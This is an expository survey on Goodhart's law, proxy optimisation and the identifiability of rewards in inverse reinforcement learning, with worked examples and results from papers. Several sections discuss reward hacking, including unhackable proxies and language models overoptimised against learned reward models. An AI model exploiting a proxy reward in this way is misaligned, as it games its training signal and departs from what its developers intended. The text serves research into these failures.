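Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge. In their formal version, each state $s$ of the world has a value $G(s)$ that the regulator cares about but cannot observe, so the regulator keeps only the states whose proxy $M(s)$ is above some threshold.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus an error, so choosing states where the proxy is high also means choosing states where the error is large. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the four kinds and say that nobody can avoid it when using an inexact measure.

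*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how its readings relate to wind damage will then badly underestimate the damage in a hurricane. The error can also come from fitting too simple a curve, since a straight line may fit well over a narrow range and fail outside it.

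In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, an engineer who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest slows the wind. Similarly, pupils' scores on two different tests may agree partly because some pupils have general test-taking skills and others do not. If a teacher coaches pupils in those skills, the scores agree less.

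*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own. Some plan around a proxy the regulator has already chosen. Others have a motive only because the regulator's incentive gave them one, as in Hanoi. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

John and colleagues group these mechanisms differently. They treat regressional and extremal Goodhart as errors of inference, which can occur without anything in the world changing. Causal and adversarial Goodhart require somebody to act on the world, and John and colleagues see no functional difference between the two. Their grouping helps in thinking about observers, because an observer's estimate already contains errors of inference before anybody uses it.

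### The best of a thousand

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Take 1,000 candidates, which could be job applicants, drugs or policies. The goal value $G$ of each is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is

$$M=G+N,$$

where the noise $N$ is also standard normal and independent of $G$. Now choose the candidate with the highest proxy.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The proxy has variance 2, so its largest value averages $3.24\times\sqrt2\approx4.6$. Because $G$ and $N$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of that value on average, so the winner's goal value averages about 2.3. More generally, if the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a candidate with proxy score $m$ has an expected goal value of $m/(1+\sigma^2)$.

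So the winner scores only half as high on the goal as on the proxy, but that is still a very good score. If we had picked by the goal itself, we would have got 3.24. Picking from more candidates raises the goal score further, but also widens the gap between the two scores. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of a million scores about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the goal.

This depends on the normal distribution having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the noise follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has tails so thick that its variance is infinite. The average goal value of the candidate with the highest proxy is then quite different:

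| Number of candidates | Normal noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy noise, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates typically has a proxy score in the hundreds. Almost all of that score is one extreme error unrelated to the goal, so picking that candidate is about as good as picking at random. The expected result is best when choosing from about six candidates, and each additional candidate makes it worse.

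*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that generalise this. The theorems compare the tail of the discrepancy, $M-G$, with the tail of the goal. If the goal has the thicker tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets thicker, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, with the goal's expected value falling as selection gets stricter. In the worst cases it falls without limit, whereas in the Cauchy example it only falls back to the average. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues think they suggest that relative tail thickness matters most.

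They also argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can write down the full human goal, so nobody can check how thick the tail of the discrepancy is, and the discrepancy can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Not knowing how thick the tail is gives a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is thick. If a bathroom scale is never wrong by more than a kilogram, the person with the highest reading will be close to the heaviest, however many people we weigh. For AI systems, the argument depends on there being very many unconstrained directions, which is believable but not proved by the theorems.

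### When can one reward stand in for another?

In reinforcement learning, the proxy and the goal are both reward functions, so researchers can ask the question exactly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known geometric picture. For each policy $\pi$, let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then

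$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\eta^\pi$. The vectors $\eta^\pi$ that some policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that involve no randomness. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible across this solid in one direction.

Call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues report a result of 2022 by Skalse and colleagues, that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true reward. The geometry suggests why. If two rewards point in different directions across the solid, then from any point inside it there is some step that goes up in one and down in the other. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does and one that is indifferent between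 all policies. (Some rewards that look different do rank all policies alike, a freedom that matters for inferring rewards from behaviour.)

This standard is very strict, though, and a proxy can fail it and still be safe to maximise. For example, a tutor can spend her time explaining, drilling or chatting. To the school, a full day of explaining is worth 2, of drilling 1 and of chatting 0. Her pay depends on her pupils' test scores, and by that measure the same days are worth 1, 2 and 0. She starts by splitting her day equally among the three, which is worth 1 on both scales.

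If she always makes the change that raises test scores fastest, she first replaces chatting with drilling. Using the wasted time this way raises both the proxy, to 5/3, and the school's goal, to 4/3. Once no chatting is left, she can raise scores further only by replacing explaining with drilling. By the time she drills all day, the proxy has reached 2, but the goal has fallen back to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between them, after projecting both onto the directions in which policies can actually differ. An angle of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the tutor and the school, the angle is 60°. If the test valued explaining at 2 and drilling at slightly less, the angle would be just under 30°. The test would still rank some pairs of days wrongly, but a tutor who maximised her scores would explain all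 day, which is what the school wants. When the value of drilling passes 2, her highest-scoring day switches to all drilling. Karwowski and colleagues find that, in general, as the proxy moves away from the true reward, the optimal policy stays at one corner of the solid for a while and then jumps to another.

Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often optimising a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They generated small artificial environments, including grids with up to 14 squares on a side, random networks of up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended them to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with gradually increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so Goodhart's law is common in these environments but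 far from universal. Because the rewards were drawn at random, this figure is rather weak evidence about rewards that people write by hand, where the mistakes are less random. They also use the same geometry to design a rule for stopping optimisation early that provably avoids the drop.

### Optimising an inferred objective

An estimate of a system's objective based on its behaviour is a proxy for that objective. The proxy may be harmless if the observer only uses it to predict what the system will do next. But people often infer an objective to help somebody achieve it or to train a machine to pursue it, and then somebody optimises the estimate.

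Suppose a landlord wants to learn how warm a tenant likes her flat. Her comfort at temperature $T$ is $25-(T-21)^2$, which is highest at 21°C. Over a cold week, he sees how many jumpers she wears at 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20°C, and suppose he can work out her exact comfort each day from this. He fits a straight line, which rises by 6 points per degree and has a correlation of 0.98 with her real comfort. The line forecasts her behaviour very well in that range. He then turns the heating up to its maximum of 35°C, where the line predicts a comfort of 116 but the true value is −171.

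This is extremal Goodhart, but he would face regressional Goodhart even if he had fitted the right curve. Suppose he estimates how much she would enjoy each of 1,000 possible improvements to the flat, and his errors are as large as the real differences between them. The one he picks will be about half as welcome as he expects. He will also have left out anything that never changed while he was watching, such as the noise from upstairs. Karwowski and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can be arbitrarily bad.

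Preferences inferred from a steady state are even worse to optimise. A helper who maximised the preferences inferred from the thin-coated agent's steady state in winter would keep it at 34°C, not the 37°C in its program. Similarly, a helper who maximised the preferences inferred from the smoker's behaviour would buy him cigarettes.

AI developers do something like the landlord's experiment on a large scale. They train a *reward model* on examples of people's choices to estimate what people prefer, and then optimise a language model against it. Karwowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that used a second, "gold standard" reward in place of the true goal, so that both could be measured. As the experimenters optimised the language model against the learned reward model, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, following a Goodhart curve. Larger reward models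 and more training data weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

There is another gap, between the objective that developers write down and what the trained system does. Maier and colleagues object to the common assumption that training on an objective yields a system that satisfies it. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data are a finite sample, and the training procedure stops before finding the optimum. An observer who infers an objective from a trained system's behaviour is therefore estimating something that already differs from the written objective, which in turn differs from what the developers wanted. (Experiments on trained agents have produced some striking cases.)

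One response is to optimise less. Maier and colleagues argue for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose systems, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. John and colleagues report that economists studying pay contracts reached a similar conclusion. If employees can distort a performance measure, the best contract ties less of their pay to it, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

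The landlord can also interact with the tenant as well as watch her. If he raises the temperature to 23°C and waits, his line predicts a comfort of 44, well above anything he has seen. Her actual comfort is 21, lower than it was at 20°C, and she opens a window.

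## How much of an objective can be recovered when the environment is known?

The landlord went wrong partly because he had seen only five temperatures. Suppose instead that an observer knows what every action leads to and how the agent turns its objective into choices, and has watched long enough to know what it does in every state. She can still recover only part of the objective. She learns more from an agent that sometimes picks the worse option than from one that never does.

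### Kalman's question

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of finding all the cost functions for which a given controller is optimal, known as *inverse optimal control*. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic cost.

A system with one state variable shows what an answer looks like. Let

$$\dot x = x+u,\qquad u=-kx.$$

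Left alone, the state drifts away from zero, and the controller pushes it back with strength $k$, which has to be greater than 1. Suppose that the controller pays $qx^2+ru^2$ per unit of time, where $q$ is the price of errors and $r$ is the price of effort. Minimising the total cost gives $k=1+\sqrt{1+q/r}$, or equivalently

$$\frac qr=k(k-2).$$

A controller with $k=3$ therefore weights errors three times as heavily as effort. The observer cannot learn $q$ and $r$ separately, but doubling both would not change the controller's behavior.

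A controller with $k=1.5$ fails the test. It still returns the state to zero, but the formula gives $q/r=-0.75$, a negative weight on errors. No objective of the assumed kind makes this controller optimal, so in this setting the claim that a system minimises such an objective can be false.

We can no longer test the claim if we allow slightly more general costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control. For our controller, $(u+1.5x)^2$ is such a cost, but it only penalises departures from what the controller already does.

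With more variables, the answer depends on the details of the task. For tasks that end at a fixed time, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives a condition under which noiseless trajectories determine the system's dynamics and, up to scale, the cost. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead and take only the first step. For some of these controllers, a continuum of objectives produces the same actions.

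### A world with two states

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked Kalman's question about a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states and a set of actions. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is less than 1.

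Their main theorem says which rewards make a given policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for arriving in each state, $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ contains those for an agent that always takes action $a$. The condition means that the agent can't gain by departing from its policy for one step and then returning to it.

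Setting $R=0$ satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment.

Now take a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B. Its best policy is to move when in A and stay when in B, which earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ from either state. Staying in A for one step before moving reduces this total to 9.

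For this policy, the theorem reduces to $R(B)\ge R(A)$. The observer learns that the agent likes B at least as much as A, but B could be worth 1, 1,000, or nothing. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In this world, their rule would give B the highest reward the observer's limits allow, whatever B is worth to the agent.

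### Shaping the reward

So far the reward has depended only on where a step ends. If it can also depend on where the step began, we get some stranger alternatives. Give each state a number $\Phi$, called its *potential*, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Let $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$. Entering B then earns $1+9-0=10$, staying there earns $1+9-10=0$, and leaving costs 10. Staying in A still earns nothing.

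The best policy is the same as before. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any history $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, which leaves only the first. So all histories that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. For example, an agent that enters B and immediately leaves gets $10-0.9\times10=1$, the same as it would have got from the original reward.

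This is *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that it always preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward does so in every environment. For example, if we add a bonus of 5 for entering B but no penalty for leaving, the agent now does better by going back and forth, which is worth about 31.6 from A, than by settling in B, which is worth 15.

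The two rewards suggest different characters, though they lead to the same behavior. The first agent is like a man who enjoys every day he lives by the sea. The second is like a man who was delighted on the day he moved there, has felt nothing since, and would be miserable if he had to leave.

The potential of 10 is also one that an economist might well have chosen. *Dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that studies the same problem, often fixes the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a normalisation from econometrics and another from machine learning as ways to pick one reward from all those that fit. The choice of reference action makes a large difference to the result:

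| | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Stay" fixed at zero | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| "Move" fixed at zero | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

All three rewards lead to the same behaviour in this world. An economist who read the second row literally would say that the agent gets nothing from being in B.

### Why an imperfect agent reveals more

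A reward in the two-state world consists of four numbers. We can replace them with two *values*, the best totals available from A and from B, and two *gaps*, the amounts the agent loses by taking the wrong action in each state. All three rows of the table have gaps of 1 but different values. The original has values of 10 and 10, and the second row has 10 and 0.

A perfect agent's behaviour shows only that both gaps are positive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all finite worlds. Even if we know all the optimal actions, we can pick any value for each state and any positive gap in value between the optimal actions and each inferior one, and some reward will fit.

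An agent that makes mistakes can also reveal how large the gaps are, if it makes costly mistakes less often. The usual model of such an agent goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its later form, the agent maximises its total reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, as though it slightly preferred to be unpredictable. The best policy is then

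$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent expects in total if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is therefore the gap between them divided by $\lambda$.

With $\lambda=1$ and a gap of 1, the agent chooses B on 73% of steps. If B were worth 3 per step, this would rise to 95%. A perfect agent would choose B every time in both cases. Zero reward would produce a fifty-fifty split, so it no longer fits the behavior in either case.

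The gaps are all that the observer gets, though. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy in which every action has some chance, and for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward produces that policy with $v$ as its value function:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The policy fixes the first term, and the observer can choose $v$ freely. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves one unknown per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to worlds with continuous states and actions.

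Cao and colleagues also point out that the original maximum-entropy formula effectively sets $v$ to a constant, so many methods tacitly assume that the agent cares only about its next reward. In the two-state world, this assumption gives the first row of the table, even if the second row is the correct one.

The theorem supplies a reward for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, including the policy of a robot whose wires are connected at random. An observer who watches an agent in only one environment therefore can't discover that it isn't maximising anything.

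Two smaller ambiguities remain after we allow for shaping. First, if a reward can depend on where a step ends, only its average affects behaviour. A rat will treat a lever that gives two grains half the time the same as one that always gives one grain, provided that it values two grains twice as much as one. Second, we cannot infer from behaviour the reward for something that never happens.

### When the environment changes

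Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question. All three rewards in the table produce the same optimal policy, so an engineer who wants a robot to copy the agent in the same world can use any of them.

Two objectives that produce the same behavior in one environment may produce different behavior in another. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People choose their habits to suit the current rules, so a model that fits those habits may fail when a government changes the rules. To predict what people will do under the new rules, a forecaster needs to know their goals.

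Suppose the observer records the second row of the table as a reward for actions, with 10 for choosing to move when in A. Then somebody locks the door between A and B. Her model predicts that the agent will push at the locked door forever and collect 10 each time. If the reward was for arriving in B, the agent has no reason to push. She could not have distinguished the two hypotheses while the door always opened.

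Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where a step ends, a reward that perfectly fits an agent's behaviour in one environment can take any values wherever a new environment works differently. Cao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, assuming the reward depends only on the state fixes it up to a constant. But this is an assumption about the agent's goal, so the observer needs a good reason for it that doesn't come from the behaviour.

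### What more data can buy

The observer can't separate immediate rewards from the value of future ones because each choice depends on their sum. To separate them, she needs data on choices in which future rewards have a different weight.

One way is to observe two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors. The table shows how often an agent with each reward chooses to be in B, with $\lambda=1$:

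| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.5 | Last step before a known deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| "Stay" fixed at zero | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| "Move" fixed at zero | 73% | 69% | 63% |

In the second row, an agent in A that wastes a step only postpones a reward of 10. The delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth for the patient agent and by half for the impatient one, so the impatient one hurries. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, identify the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough, a condition they define precisely. An experimenter can lower the effective discount factor by ending each trial at random. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and each step has a 4 in 9 chance of being the last, the effective factor is 0.5.

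A second setting also makes the choice model testable. If no single reward fits both sets of choices, at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

However, the settings have to differ enough to be useful. If the second agent has a discount factor of 0.89, the second row predicts 75% instead of 73%, and being fairly sure of the difference would take roughly two thousand observed choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, about two dozen would be enough.

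Deadlines help identify the reward for the same reason. On the last step the agent has no future to consider, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the agent gets at the end, its behaviour as the deadline approaches can determine the rest of the reward up to a constant. The result also requires that the agent can reach every state and that its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

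An observer may also want to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without identifying its reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that watching the agent in several environments can guarantee this if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent.

If the agent can answer questions, the observer can ask it to compare short pieces of history. Under the original reward, a step that enters B and a step that stays in B are equally good, but under the reward in the second row, entering is better by 10. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of history determine the reward completely, except for steps that can't happen. Noise helps here too, because if the agent always answered correctly, the observer would learn which piece it prefers but not by how much.

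### Experiments chosen by the observer

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their agents never make mistakes, so she cannot use noise to measure the gaps.

They first set aside two ambiguities that no experiment can remove. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes what an agent does, so they treat rewards that differ only in these ways as equivalent. Experiments also can't rule out zero reward, because an agent with no preferences may behave exactly like one that has them, so they don't require the observer to detect when the reward is zero.

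Whether the rest can be recovered depends on the experiment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x and passes through a square y on the way. It may like y, or y may just happen to be on the route. After the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent goes out of its way to visit y. In another arrangement, it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4. From this, the experimenter can estimate roughly how much the agent values y relative to x.

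If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, she needs few experiments. She pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Only the chosen states can be the best, so each round halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, she offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

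Suppose a rat likes grain most and a cat least. If it leaves its water for a gamble with a 10% chance of the cat and a 90% chance of grain, but stays when the chance of the cat is 20%, then the value it places on water is between 80% and 90% of the way from cat to grain. For a world with 1,024 states, finding the best state takes 10 experiments and finding the worst takes another 10. Seven rounds of gambles then place every other state to within 1% of the range. These 27 experiments are enough because each one reveals the agent's choice in every state at once. The method also requires the agent to understand the new rules each time, which would probably be difficult for a rat.

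Amin and Singh tested a more realistic version in simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. Amin and Singh proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case, and proved that this rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

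An agent's objective is harder to recover when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that watching one fixed pair of players can leave a player's reward undetermined. It aims instead for a reward that predicts how the player will respond to the other player's strategies.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows exactly how the agent chooses. Some errors in this assumption do no harm. If she has the wrong value of $\lambda$, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that she recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant. (That does matter if she wants to compare the reward with a cost that she knows in other units.)

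An error in the discount factor is more serious. The original agent has a discount factor of 0.9. If an observer thinks it is 0.99 and sets the reward for staying to zero, she infers a reward of $1/(1-0.99)=100$ for entering B, when the correct figure is 10. Her model still predicts the 73% exactly, so she has no reason to suspect the error.

If entering B now carries a penalty of 20, her model predicts that an agent in A will still enter B on about 55% of steps, but the real agent will do so on only about one step in 22,000. She would make the same mistake with the original form of the reward. She would correctly infer a reward of 1 per step, but she would be wrong about how long the agent will go on valuing it.

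Mistakes that have nothing to do with the stakes cause even larger errors. Suppose a rat always wants the passage that leads to the grain, but stumbles into the other one once every thousand trips. The noisy-choice model treats the stumbles as a result of preference, so fitting it gives a gap of $\ln 999\approx6.9$, whether the other passage is slightly longer or contains a cat. If there is a cat, the model with the true gap predicts almost no stumbles, so its predictions are wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is enough to make the inferred gap far too small.

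In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed choice model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They also test how well the standard models tolerate errors in parameters such as the discount factor, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2023 result that, for continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the choice model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

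More data about the same behaviour would not help, because the observer already knows the policy exactly in these examples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that first estimates how the agent behaves and then solves a linear equation for a normalised reward, with bounds on the error in each stage. Those bounds apply to the reward implied by the choice model. If the agent doesn't choose as the model says, that reward is still well defined and the method may estimate it very accurately, but it need not be the agent's own.

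*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, mentions two ways the observer can try to improve the choice model. Some researchers add known human failings to the model by hand. In the rat's case, this would mean adding a term for its stumbles. Others try to learn the model from data, which means no longer assuming that the observer knows how the agent chooses.

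## Can behaviour alone fix goals, beliefs and rationality together?

An observer who doesn't know how an agent chooses can try to learn that from its behaviour too. But then she has to infer what the agent wants, what it believes and how well it plans, and she sees only the combined effect of all three.

### A planner and a reward

A father plays chess with his six-year-old daughter and loses every game. He might want to win and be a terrible player. He might want her to win and be good at letting her. Or he might be thinking about work and moving the pieces out of habit.

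*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is completely general. It describes an agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. As before, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy.

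Every reward fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$. Three pairs are especially simple:

- A fixed habit: the planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- A perfect maximiser: the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
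- A perfect minimiser: the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

More generally, if a goal and a level of skill together fit the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits. For example, if the father's play fits a bad player who wants to win, it also fits a good player who wants to lose.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. Rearranging the maze worked for Amin and Singh only because they assumed that the agent never made mistakes. If the agent might instead always choose the worst route by its own standards, a long detour to visit a square could mean either that it likes the square or that it dislikes it, and its behaviour in any new maze would fit both explanations.

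This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. The *regret* of a helper's policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the regret at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose the helper must hand over one of two boxes without knowing which is worth 1 to the agent and which is worth −1. Handing over the wrong box gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other method guarantees a lower average.

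### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the theory.

Some invented numbers show why this fails. Suppose the shortest program for the father's policy is a million bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes 100 bits. Any planner and reward that together produce this policy must then take at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise the pair plus the instruction would be a shorter program for the policy. Writing down the fixed habit takes the million bits and perhaps another 100 to say that the planner ignores the reward and that the reward is zero, so it is within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair. The same argument works for the maximiser and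 the minimiser.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward from the pair with both reversed. A planner that picks the worst option differs from one that picks the best by a single comparison sign, and reversing the reward takes only a minus sign.

These results depend on the programming language, since a language could use a single symbol for the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the right pair is more complex than the three simple ones. Their main argument is that our judgements about what is rational contain a lot of information that is not in the behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Anyone who puts this bias into the planner has to say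 how large it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what the rational choice would have been, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is plausible for people, but less so for systems that somebody built in two parts. The shortest description of a chess engine's policy is very likely its search procedure followed by the function it uses to score positions, so the right pair is about as short as any. But a description of the policy as a habit is about as short, because the shortest program for the habit would contain the same search procedure and scoring function, with the whole thing labelled as a habit.

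Other measures of complexity do no better. Counting running time as well does not count against the habit, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. If we count only the complexity of the reward, the habit scores best with a reward of zero, and if we count only that of the planner, the maximiser and the minimiser score very well. We could exclude all three by requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. But we could still meet that requirement by using the habit in some states and the maximiser in the rest, which lets us divide the complexity between planner and reward however we like.

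### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that she can't infer from observation. People must share many of them, since we often agree about what someone else wants and when they are being foolish. One is that a person's social security number shouldn't affect how much they pay for chocolate.

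Fairly modest normative assumptions can settle a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers an agent's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as short-sightedness. Suppose the smoker hands his cigarettes to his wife every morning and begs for them back every evening. An observer who allows for short-sightedness and no other bias can conclude that he wants to stop and that the evenings are lapses. A steady-state density could not support this judgement. But the judgement depends on the observer's assumption, because a different observer could treat the evenings as showing what he really wants and the mornings as fits of anxiety.

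### Beliefs that follow Bayes's rule

An observer who can see a system's internal states has more evidence than behaviour alone provides. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when the observer can consistently interpret those states as beliefs.

They start with a *machine*, which has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a possibly random rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. An *interpretation* adds a model of a hidden world that produces the inputs, and a map $\psi$ from each state of the machine to a belief about that world. Write $\psi(h\mid y)$ for the probability that state $y$ gives to the hidden state $h$. Write $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$ for the model's probability that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and produces the input $s$. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever $s$ can take the machine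 from $y$ to $y'$,

$$\psi(h'\mid y')=\frac{\sum_{h}\kappa(h',s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid y)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid y)}.$$

This is Bayes's rule. The new state has to stand for the belief that a Bayesian would reach from the old belief and the input. (The condition says nothing about inputs that the model considers impossible.)

One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. Suppose it counts up by one for heads and down by one for tails. We can interpret it as trying to work out which of two coins somebody is tossing, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, and each tail halves them. So if the machine starts at zero with even odds, a count of $n$ stands for odds of $2^n$ to 1. A count of 2 means the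 machine is 80% sure of the first coin.

But we could equally suppose that one coin lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four. Each head then triples the odds, and a count of 2 means that the machine is 90% sure. Nothing in the machine favours either interpretation. Both would remain consistent even if nobody were tossing a coin and the inputs just alternated, because the condition depends only on the machine. Virgo and colleagues deliberately differ here from the free energy principle, which derives a system's beliefs from its actual environment, because they want to allow for a reasoner that is consistent but wrong.

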